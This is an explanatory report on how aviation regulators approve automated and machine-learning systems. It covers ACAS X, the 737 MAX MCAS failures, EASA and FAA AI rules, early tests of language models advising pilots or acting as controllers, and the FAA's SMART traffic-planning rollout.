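Tables also need a lot of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the uncompressed output at hundreds of gigabytes. One current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. The team trained small neural networks to reproduce simplified versions of the tables, and the best designs got at least 97% of the entries right. A much smaller table stores the correct answers for the rest. The team could compare every listed state, so the combination matched the original at all of them. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this test.

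### An approved standard without a product

The FAA began supporting work on a TCAS replacement around 2010. Researchers built a statistical model of aircraft encounters from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States. They used it to simulate large numbers of encounters, and spent 15 months alternately testing and adjusting the replacement's logic to balance safety against needless alerts.

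Two main series of development flights followed, with 279 scripted encounters. Katz and colleagues report that the tests exposed several performance problems and let the team check its simulations against real flights. There were too few flights to demonstrate the required safety level, so the safety case depended on simulation, as it had for TCAS. Airline pilots then used ACAS Xa across the United States in a nine-month operational evaluation, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and in how it tracks other aircraft.

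RTCA, a standards body whose committees include regulators, manufacturers and pilots' unions, published the required design in *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* (2018). The FAA's standard for manufacturers took effect on February 28, 2020. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* brought international acceptance in November 2022. European airlines had to wait for the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025), which accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS.

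The Air Current reports that ACAS X cut nuisance alerts by 65% and collision risk by 20%. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in March 2022, but by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied to certify an ACAS X unit under the agency's standard, according to Maggard. The FAA had still not certified a commercial version by early 2026.

Airlines have little reason to adopt ACAS Xa quickly, because they can keep using the TCAS they own. The FAA effectively requires the new system only on entirely new aircraft designs. A product manager at ACSS, which makes collision avoidance equipment, expects ACAS Xa to reach service between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress intervenes, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026).

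The 2020 standard let companies seek permission to build ACAS Xa, but no airline could use it without an approved unit and installation. The system therefore still counts as unapproved under the rule for counting approvals, at least 17 years after researchers proposed it in the 2000s. Counting the standard as the approval would make the wait at least ten years. The difference is due more to demand than to doubts about safety.

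### How far the precedent goes

Katz and colleagues see the move from TCAS to ACAS X as a significant step toward accepting more complex decision-making systems. Regulators accepted a standard whose advice comes from an optimization rather than hand-written rules. They relied on agreed measures of safety, a realistic model of encounters, large simulations and a smaller number of flights. Developers of other advisory systems could build a case in the same way.

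The analogy is much weaker for a language model. The ACAS X table is fixed, and its vertical logic has only five inputs. Even at hundreds of gigabytes, the table holds fewer than a trillion values, which a computer can check one by one. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces could receive 10<sup>50</sup> prompts of ten pieces each, so nobody could check them all. Its developers would also struggle to define the correct answer to each prompt, whereas the ACAS X table serves as its own specification.

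ACAS Xa also requires little adjustment from pilots. It uses the same advisories and low-altitude limits as TCAS, partly so that crews can move between the two systems. Regulators accepted a new way of producing familiar advice, but the authority of that advice did not change. To approve a cockpit language model, they would have to accept a new method and a new role at the same time.

### The 737 MAX: authority without enough checking

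On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led the aircraft's automation to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled at steep angles. MCAS moved the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. The early design could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in rare high-speed maneuvers. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed a check on the forces acting on the aircraft, so a single sensor measuring the angle of the airflow could trigger MCAS.

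The review did not fully account for this growth in authority. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about the expanded system. Manuals for U.S. airlines did not describe MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize a false activation and respond correctly within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

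The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after many other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing's revised MCAS still acts automatically but has far less authority. It compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. It concerned how the FAA approves airliners, including how much of the work it delegates to manufacturers' employees. Several provisions deal directly with what went wrong on the MAX:

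- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change the flight path without the pilot's input.
- The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain critical safety findings.
- Safety assessments of significant design changes must use realistic pilot response times and consider effects on the whole aircraft.
- New airliner designs certified after December 2022 must have a modern crew alerting system that distinguishes urgent warnings from lesser ones.

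Congress later exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX from the alerting deadline, provided that Boeing made other safety improvements. The rest of the law remained in force, so besides grounding one aircraft, the accidents had a lasting effect on approval.

After the Dulles and Cerritos accidents, officials demanded automated warnings sooner, but the MAX accidents made them want more evidence before trusting automation. Accidents like the MAX ones could delay cockpit language models. A developer may argue that such a model is safe because the pilot makes the final decision, but Boeing's safety case for MCAS also relied on pilots to catch the system's mistakes. The FAA now has much more reason to ask whether pilots would catch them in time.

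## Aviation rules for machine learning, 2018–2026

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, set up a task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) included a timetable in which regulators would approve the first AI assistance for pilots in 2025. Neither EASA nor the FAA seems to have announced such an approval by December 2026.

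Both were still deciding what evidence to require for machine learning, in which software learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. EASA had proposed its first rule but left generative AI for later.

### Why the usual checks do not work

Developers of aviation software start with what the aircraft must do, divide that into requirements for each system and each piece of software, and then write code to meet them. Suppose one requirement is to warn the crew when cabin pressure falls to the level found at 10,000 feet. An inspector can find the line of code that makes the comparison, check the number in it and look up the test. The inspector can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

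During training, a computer adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers used in its calculations, until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that this breaks the chain of requirements, because nobody can trace thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic to a higher-level purpose. Failure analysis, in which engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the effects, also becomes harder because they may be unable to identify all the ways a network can go wrong.

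A model can score well on tests by relying on irrelevant features. EASA gives the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs with fairly good accuracy by detecting snow in the background. It would presumably have failed on a wolf photographed without snow.

A network with fixed weights gives the same output every time it receives the same input. According to EASA, the difficulty is predicting its output for a new input. Even a change to the input too slight for a person to notice can alter the output.

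### What developers would have to show instead

EASA's solution is "learning assurance", which means examining the data and the training as well as the finished software. Avionics International (2021) quotes the agency's aim of opening the black box "as much as practicable". Learning assurance could apply, for example, to a camera system that spots other aircraft.

The developer first declares an operating domain, the conditions in which the system should work. For the camera, these might include daylight, certain kinds of weather and aircraft above a certain size. EASA treats this declaration as a substitute for requirements tracing, according to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Although engineers cannot identify which rule produced an output, they can check whether it arose in conditions the developer had covered.

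Six such conditions, with ten ranges each, make a million combinations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) offers a method for defining the domain because developers have had little guidance on how to do it.

The data must represent the whole domain and carry correct labels, and the developer must keep the test data separate from the training data. If nearly all the training pictures show aircraft against blue sky, the system may miss one against a forest.

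The developer must also show that the model generalizes, meaning that it performs adequately on data it has never seen. To be 95% confident that the camera misses fewer than one aircraft in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent test encounters without a miss, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. For one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million. Successive frames of the same video are not independent, and the result holds only if the test encounters resemble those in service.

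Checks continue after approval, since performance may decline if, for example, new kinds of drones appear. A simpler conventional system can also monitor the model's output and take over when it goes outside safe limits. The FAA wants researchers to explain why a backup that can guarantee safe performance should not be the main system. One possible answer is that the backup is less useful. For example, if a language model's advice failed a check, the backup might only display the ordinary checklist.

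These demands suit a camera much better than a language model, whose operating domain has no obvious limits because a pilot can say almost anything to it. A developer could restrict the model to certain failures and manuals, but that would remove part of the reason for using a language model.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US government research project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify even simpler networks with confidence.

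### EASA's levels and the five role stages

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they decide for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defines Levels 1 to 3, and EASA has since added a Level 0 for systems that analyze information without interacting directly with the person who uses the results. The table matches the levels to the role stages used for past technologies.

| Role stage | Closest EASA level | What EASA's level means |
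|---|---|---|
| Background analysis | 0 | The system has no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision |
| Information | 1A | The system improves what a person perceives or understands |
| Recommendation | 1B | The system helps a person choose a decision or action |
| Binding advice | None, but probably 1B | The person still acts, whatever the procedures require |
| Automatic action | 2A and 2B | The system acts under the supervision of a person who can override it |
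| Automatic action | 3A | The system has full authority, but a person can still step in |
| Automatic action | 3B | Nobody can override the system |

The match is imperfect because EASA's levels depend on who makes the decision and who can override it, while procedures determine whether advice is binding. A machine learning equivalent of TCAS would probably have stayed at Level 1B when the rules changed in 2003 to make pilots follow TCAS. EASA makes finer distinctions once the machine can act. The Airbus autopilot mode that flies TCAS maneuvers would be at Level 2, since the pilot can take over.

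An LLM that recommends actions to an airline crew would be at Level 1B, in the category that EASA expected regulators to approve first. In deciding how much evidence a developer needs, EASA also considers how much harm a failure could cause, so a Level 1B system that gives emergency advice could need far more evidence than a Level 2 system that does a trivial task.

### The FAA's roadmap

In 2022, an advisory committee recommended that the FAA write an AI roadmap to reduce uncertainty in the industry. The FAA published one in 2024. It distinguishes learned AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing during use. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require any system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The industry still lacks an accepted way to show that a learned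 system meets this requirement. Learning AI might need new regulations, and the FAA has made it a lower priority.

An LLM with fixed weights would count as learned AI. Its developer could use records from service to train a better version, but would have to provide evidence for each new version before using it. An airline could not simply connect its cockpits to an AI company's current online model. An approved model might be well behind the newest ones by the time crews received it.

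The FAA also objects to treating AI as a person, writing that "AI cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". It worries that pilots will expect a machine to fail in the ways a human does, and that nobody will be sure who is responsible. It specifically warns against pilots thinking they can reason or negotiate with the system. This position is awkward for cockpit LLMs, which hold conversations and which some developers market as copilots.

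The roadmap favors starting with low-risk uses, such as on experimental aircraft and small drones, and later applying the lessons to airliners. Its three examples of AI for aircraft are solving equations that would otherwise take too long to solve in flight, recognizing features in images, and perceiving the surroundings. It discusses LLMs only as possible tools for engineers, who might use them to write and test software or to look for gaps in safety reports, and it warns that LLMs may invent material even in these uses.

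The FAA also cites the collision-avoidance system ACAS X as a product of machine learning, but this uses the term loosely. Engineers calculated the system's lookup table and can inspect every entry, so regulators' acceptance of it does not establish how to approve a neural network.

The roadmap schedules two draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gives no dates for the formal guidance, the industry standard or any approvals. The FAA thought internationally agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

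It planned to update the roadmap periodically, but no second version seems to have appeared. In July 2026, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reported that the FAA and EASA were both still developing guidance.

The two agencies ask for slightly different things. EASA wants an ethics assessment, for example, which the FAA leaves out of its roadmap except where bias affects safety. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) compares the two approaches and suggests ways for them to coexist if the agencies cannot agree on one. Until the agencies agree, a developer may have to prepare two sets of evidence to sell a system in both Europe and the United States.

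### Draft rules, and where they leave generative AI

EASA published its first proposed rule on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It sets general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. According to EASA's announcement, reprinted by Avionics and Testing Innovations as *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and defers generative AI to a future extension. In supervised learning, the training examples come with correct answers, such as pictures labeled "aircraft" or "no aircraft".

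The public comment period closed in March 2026. When Ryan reported on the proposal in September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. That will be a large job, because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, from aircraft certification to pilot licensing and ground handling.

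Some pilots may resist. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European pilots' association considers "black box" systems unsuitable. American airline pilots' objections did not stop TCAS II, but Congress ordered airlines to install that system, and a similar order for LLMs is unlikely soon.

EASA has considered LLMs in a separate document, the third issue of its concept paper on AI. A concept paper is not binding and lets the agency try out ideas before it writes rules. EASA (2026) released the draft in June and took comments until August 12. According to mefby, the draft would allow off-the-shelf models, but only where a failure would have limited consequences.

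Two other ideas in the draft could help developers of cockpit LLMs. If a developer showed that a system made flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also collect evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real operations but nobody relies on it. Piedmont Airlines tested TCAS in much the same way in 1981, with displays that its crews could not see.

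Manufacturers also need an agreed technical standard. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working on one since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft deliberately limited to supervised learning and to models that stop learning before they enter service. The first edition does not fit LLMs, because developers usually begin by training them to predict text and often add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

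The draft also covers software only up to assurance level C, the third strictest of five, whereas the most critical TCAS software must meet level B. It would therefore not cover a neural network that gave equally critical advice, even if the developer used only supervised learning.

The table shows where generative models stood in each document.

| Document | Status | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
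| EASA's first proposed rule | Awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 | Deferred |
| EASA's second proposed rule | Not yet published in September 2026 | Depends on the first rule, which defers them |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Included, with limits on off-the-shelf models |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in October 2026 | Outside the scope of the first edition |
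| FAA's roadmap | Published July 2024 | Discussed only as engineering tools |

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed rule based on it 20 months later. If the third issue takes as long to lead to a proposal, one covering LLMs would appear around February 2028. This estimate treats the third issue as finished in June 2026, although EASA released only a draft that month.

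An approval could come before the rule. EASA wrote in 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which the FAA also uses for novel designs.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to most aviation products. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that officials must take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements.

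In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for AI in regulated products by up to a year, to August 2028. The delay may take some pressure off EASA, but it would not set a date for approving AI in aircraft or prevent an earlier approval. Approval depends much more on EASA's own rules and its decisions on individual projects.

### Scoring the timetables

The approval dates in EASA's roadmaps came from the industry. When Avionics International (2020) asked about the 2025 date, a representative replied that it was the target of the companies that had applied for certification, the first of which applied in 2019. The agency combined these industry forecasts with deadlines for its own guidance, so the forecasts and the deadlines need separate scores.

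| Milestone | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2023 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI assistance for crews | 2025 | 2025, perhaps earlier | Apparently missed |
| Single-pilot airliners | 2030 | About 2035 | Too early to score |
| Autonomous airliners | 2035 | After 2050 | Too early to score |

EASA's forecast dates for the more distant milestones slipped by more than the time that passed between forecasts. Between February 2020 and May 2023, the date for single-pilot airliners was pushed back five years and the date for autonomous airliners at least 15. EASA said it had always expected to adjust the first timetable, and that an aggressive schedule had helped it produce guidance early. Such a schedule may be a good way to organize a regulator's work, but it makes the dates poor forecasts.

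The 2023 version kept the 2025 date, even though it was only two years away. It was broader and covered air traffic control and other parts of aviation, so approval of a ground-based system could have satisfied it. The FAA's SMART planning tool would not count, since it is American and needed no aircraft certificate. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described AI assistance for aircrew as under exploration. This supports, but does not prove, the view that no approval had happened.

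EASA did better with its own guidance. It planned Level 1 guidance for 2021 and published it that December. It planned Level 2 guidance for 2022 but released a draft in February 2023 and the final version in March 2024, about 14 months after the end of the planned year. It first planned Level 3 guidance for 2024, then for 2025, and released a draft in June 2026, about 17 months after the end of 2024. Final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 is due in 2026, but that is unlikely because comments were still unanswered in September.

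The standards committee has also run late. It meant to publish its first report, a statement of the problems, within six months of forming in 2019, but EUROCAE dates the report to the end of 2020, at least six months late. The first ballot on the standard itself, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in June 2027.

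### The first cockpit neural network

The best-documented attempt to certify machine learning for the cockpit is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss startup Daedalean and the American equipment maker Avidyne. Its neural network detects objects that an aircraft might hit, from birds to helicopters. In *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, Warwick calls it a modest beginning, meant to help a single pilot in a small aircraft.

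Daedalean worked with EASA on the idea of learning assurance and applied for permission to install the system in December 2021. Four months later, the FAA issued a paper on the special questions the system raised. At the time, Daedalean expected certification in 2023 and, by 2024, an upgrade that could control an aircraft during an emergency landing.

Warwick wrote in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the date had slipped to late 2024 or early 2025. In mid-2025 Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA, but it was still working toward the certificate. Neither company seems to have announced a certificate since.

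If PilotEye is still unapproved, it has waited five years since its application, and that figure should be recorded as a minimum waiting time. The minimum is about seven years if counted from the first applications for any AI-based aircraft system. Some of that time went into inventing a method that later applicants can reuse, so they may move faster. But PilotEye only informs the pilot of a small aircraft, and its developers can test it against pictures with known answers. A language model that recommends actions to an airline crew would need approval for a later role stage, in a larger aircraft, without such a clear test of its accuracy.

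## Language models and AI planning tools in aviation, 2022–2026

By December 2026 the FAA was using SMART, an AI traffic-planning system it bought from Air Space Intelligence, to recommend flight routes across the whole United States. Language models that advise airline crews, by contrast, had been used only in simulators. SMART reached nationwide use less than seven months after it became publicly known. But it probably does not use a language model, so its quick adoption is only indirect evidence of how long approval of LLMs will take.

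Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have tried LLMs at every role stage. The table gives an example of each, with SMART for comparison.

| Role stage | Example | Uses an LLM? | Furthest use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background analysis | Search tool for accident records | Yes | Research prototype |
| Information | CHATATC, which summarizes past traffic restrictions | Yes | Research prototype |
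| Recommendation | LeRAAT, which advises an airline crew | Yes | Flight simulator |
| Recommendation | SMART, which advises traffic managers | Apparently not | Nationwide service |
| Binding advice | Chatbots in the role of air traffic controller | Yes | Replay of one recorded flight |
| Automatic action | Software agent that resolves traffic conflicts | Yes | Simulated airspace |

The chatbot controllers are at the binding stage because pilots normally have to follow a controller's instructions.

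### Searching accident and traffic records

LLMs are easiest to introduce in background analysis, where an analyst has days to check an answer and no flight immediately depends on it. After the Washington collision of January 2025, the FAA said it was using machine learning and language modeling to scan incident reports for other dangerous locations. That description could cover older text-analysis software as well as LLMs.

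*Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool for answering questions about US accident records from 1990 to 2025. The paper cites earlier work in which even models trained on aviation text invented material in 15 to 25% of their answers to technical questions. To address this, the tool keeps the facts in a database. When a user asks for accidents involving Boeing 737s, the LLM translates the question into a database query and writes its answer from the records that come back. An analyst can inspect both the query and the records.

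The answer can still be wrong if the records are inconsistent. The same aircraft type may appear as "B737-800", "737-800" and "Boeing 737-800", and a search that treats these as different types will count too few accidents. The software flags likely duplicates, but a person has to merge them. The team reports better accuracy than with an LLM alone, although it had not finished or evaluated every part of the design.

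CHATATC does a similar job for traffic managers. Its developers trained it on more than 80,000 records of ground delay programs, in which the FAA holds flights at their departure airports because the destination cannot handle them all. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers deliberately chose a task that was not safety-critical.

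### How LeRAAT advises a crew

LeRAAT, the Stanford system that advised pilots to continue an approach with failed hydraulics, shows how a cockpit LLM might work. It stays in the background until a warning appears or the pilot asks for help. Schlichting and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. The simulator sends the aircraft's warning messages, flight data, and autopilot and autothrottle settings to a server.
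2. The server searches the aircraft manuals. The team had already split these into short, overlapping passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The server converts the current situation in the same way and picks the ten passages with the closest numbers.
3. The server adds the weather and available runways at nearby airports, and sends everything to GPT-4o.
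4. GPT-4o writes a short recommendation, which appears in a window in the cockpit. The pilot can type follow-up questions.

Giving GPT-4o the manual makes it less likely to invent a procedure. But the search ranks passages by similarity to the query, so it can rank a relevant passage too low. GPT-4o receives only the top ten passages and would miss a decisive limitation in the eleventh.

The three pilots who tried the system also flew a second scenario, a fuel imbalance on the way from Miami to San Francisco. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and ranked the airports where the crew could land. All three valued this help with diversions, and one, an A320 pilot, said other systems lack it. They wanted to speak to the system rather than type, and they wanted it to have more information about runways and the official notices that warn pilots of hazards and closures. Without those notices, it could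 recommend an airport whose runway is closed.

The team did not measure how often the advice was wrong or whether pilots would notice, and six simulated flights were too few to establish either. If each pilot flew both scenarios and the advice was right every time, the true error rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. The two scenarios were also demonstrations rather than a random sample of emergencies.

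Acubed, Airbus's innovation center in Silicon Valley, supported the project, so at least one airliner manufacturer is interested in the idea. But the team expects LLMs to be most useful in private flying, where pilots have less training, and had already begun a larger study there. The first approval might therefore be for a small aircraft, as it was for Garmin's Autoland. That would set an important precedent, but it would not allow an LLM to advise an airline crew.

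### Language models as air traffic controllers

Ghazanfari and colleagues tested whether LLMs could talk to a pilot as a controller does. They transcribed 36 radio exchanges from a Cessna's tour of San Francisco Bay. They fed the pilot's words to a model one transmission at a time and compared its replies with those of the real controllers.

The team tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with five sets of instructions. Some runs also gave the model a transcript from a different flight as an example, and some replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's to see whether old mistakes were causing new ones. The team ran every combination three times, which produced 19,440 replies.

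Another model, GPT-5.5, graded 4,500 of these replies from 1 to 5. They averaged about 4.1 for handling call signs and for brevity, but only about 2.1 for operational correctness. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness. These scores are inflated in one respect, because the team selected for grading only the replies that most resembled the real controller's.

A human expert graded 180 of the replies more generously, giving an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. Correctness scored lowest in both sets of grades, but the two sets are not independent because the expert could see GPT-5.5's scores while grading.

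Longer instructions made the models' responses worse. Under the most detailed set, models began answering "Roger" when the pilot needed a real instruction. Each "Roger" then became part of the conversation and made the next one more likely. In one case, the model failed to end radar service and hand the pilot over to the Hayward controllers. When the team put the real controller's earlier replies into the conversation, the model handled the same moment correctly. But after processing real wind and pressure readings in the conversation, models also gave unprompted readings with made-up values.

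The test was harsh because the models had no radar, and a controller who could not see any aircraft would also give some bad instructions. The team concludes that better prompts will not close the gap and that models need live traffic and weather data. Stronger models released since then may do better, but they would need the same data. For now, the team would keep LLMs out of the control loop and use them to draft routine transmissions, train controllers in simulators, and screen recordings.

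A controller's wrong instruction is more dangerous when it is delivered fluently, because listeners use fluency to judge how closely to check what they hear. Pilots can catch some errors, such as a wrong call sign, but they usually cannot see the traffic that makes an instruction unsafe.

*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which an LLM agent resolved conflicts among several simulated aircraft by itself, with reasoning close to human level. The agent could send commands to the simulator and learn from a library of earlier cases. The result suggests that access to traffic data matters a great deal, though simulated aircraft are much more predictable than real ones.

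### Language models as judges of traffic safety

Darrell and colleagues gave LLMs an easier task, judging after the event whether traffic had been safe. They studied Half Moon Bay, a California airport without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions to one another by radio. The team wrote 100 scenarios based on real examples, and pilots reviewed them. They gave the models six scenarios as examples and tested them on the other 94. For each scenario, the models received a weather report and a transcript of the radio calls, and had to label the situation "nominal" or "danger".

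The table shows each model's best result. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Dangers missed, of 63 | False alarms, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |

These are good results for models that the team had not trained for the task. Qwen, which made the fewest errors, is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. But the team tried six ways of prompting each model and chose the best by its score on the same 94 scenarios, so performance on new ones would probably be lower. Mistral's accuracy fell from 90% to 36% when the team added six examples to a prompt that asked it to reason step by step, so a regulator would have to approve the prompt along with the model.

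The larger obstacle is that two-thirds of the test scenarios were dangerous, whereas danger is rare in real traffic. If, for example, one real situation in 1,000 were dangerous, Qwen's false-alarm rate of about 6.5% would produce roughly 65 false alarms for every real danger. A safety analyst could work through those after the flights had landed, but pilots who heard them live would soon stop listening, as airlines feared would happen with the collision warning systems of the 1970s.

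This test also did not require the models to interpret poor radio recordings or flight paths. The full system is meant to use audio, aircraft positions and charts too, but the team has tried that on only one real recording. In that trial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a pilot who had turned in front of an aircraft already on final approach.

### SMART, from first report to nationwide use

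On April 17, 2026, The Air Current reported that the FAA was quietly developing SMART, AI software to manage air traffic, and that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford was personally leading the effort. Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for the work. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the same day that the software could alert a controller to a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead.

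On June 22, the FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) that Air Space Intelligence had won a contract for two linked systems. The first collects the data on traffic demand and airport capacity that the agency's national command center uses. The second, SMART, builds on it to predict congestion and suggest changes to schedules and routes, mainly before aircraft depart. Managers had been piecing this information together from many screens and spreadsheets. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the technology "commercially proven" because airlines already used it. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that skeptics doubted whether a tool for airline dispatchers would scale to the whole country.

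The FAA put SMART into use around Washington on September 21, 13 weeks after the contract announcement. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that its first use was to help reschedule flights after bad weather. It combines more than 200 streams of data. *FAA's AI Rollout Followed by Nationwide Ground Stop* (Chen, 2026) reports that specialists near Washington review its recommendations and decide which to pass on to local controllers, who make the final decision.

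In a letter dated October 9, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART and answer a long list of questions by October 19 (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). All the signers named in the reports are Democrats. One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, had said a week before the letter that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

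The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centers on November 10 without pausing. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation around Washington would come before any national rollout. Counting from September 21, the 90 days would have ended on December 20, and the expansion came on day 50.

### What is inside SMART, and who approved it

Nothing the FAA has published suggests that SMART contains a generative model. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes AI that analyzes schedules, weather and capacity to predict traffic flows. Reuters calls the method predictive analytics, and Duffy called it "dumb AI". These descriptions fit forecasting and optimization software, which learns from numerical data and produces numerical output. But the lawmakers asked which AI models SMART uses, and the FAA does not seem to have answered in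 public. An LLM could be writing summaries or explanations somewhere in the system.

The FAA selected the product, put it into service and was responsible for evaluating it, so no separate regulator had to approve it. FAA procedures normally call for an In-Service Decision, a formal finding that a system is ready for operational use. The lawmakers asked who had made that decision, when and on what basis, and whether the Department of Transportation had dictated the launch date. They also asked for the signed safety assessment. Without that information, outsiders can date the approval to September 21 but cannot identify the evidence behind it.

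A White House memorandum on federal use of AI classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", so an agency must test it before use, train its operators and get an independent review of its likely effects. The FAA might argue that a planning tool does not control traffic, in which case the lawmakers wanted to see the written decision to exempt it.

By mid-November, managers had used SMART's advice to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of about 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to FAA results reported in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). The total of about 30 hours of flying time saved is a modest benefit for a system that costs $875 million over 12 years, though the system had barely started. The figures measure efficiency but do not show how many recommendations the specialists rejected, or whether any accepted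 ones made a sector of airspace too busy.

### Whether planning advice is safety-critical

The FAA's main answer to its critics is that controllers, not SMART, keep aircraft apart. SMART plans hours or more ahead, while controllers separate aircraft over the next several minutes and TCAS advises pilots less than a minute before a predicted collision. A bad recommendation from SMART would have to get past the specialists, the controllers and finally TCAS to cause a collision. The vendors, Thales and Air Space Intelligence, made the same case in the spring, saying in E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* that the project would not replace controllers' second-to-second decisions.

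Critics reply that people with the final say may still follow a machine too readily. In their letter, the lawmakers cite decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This bias is stronger in overworked people, and American controllers are already short-staffed. The lawmakers had also heard that some frontline workers learned of the rollout only days beforehand, or not at all, so they had little chance to learn when to distrust the tool.

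Planning also determines how hard the controllers' job is. Suppose the controllers of one sector can safely handle 15 aircraft at once, and a faulty forecast leads SMART to send 20. The controllers still have full authority to keep the aircraft apart, but they must do so with a third more traffic than they can safely handle. Because SMART gives every center the same forecast, one error could also overload several sectors at once.

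Human planners make mistakes like this too, using worse information. SMART's effect on flight safety depends on whether its mistakes are rarer or smaller than theirs, and the FAA has not published a comparison. Bedford told Reuters that "we'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools". If so, wrong recommendations will affect decisions too.

The FAA seems right that a single bad recommendation is very unlikely to cause a collision. That justifies lighter testing than TCAS needed, but it is a poor reason to keep the testing secret. The system's role may also grow. The alert Duffy described in April, which would prompt a controller to change a particular aircraft's path, is much closer to a controller's work than rescheduling flights after a storm is.

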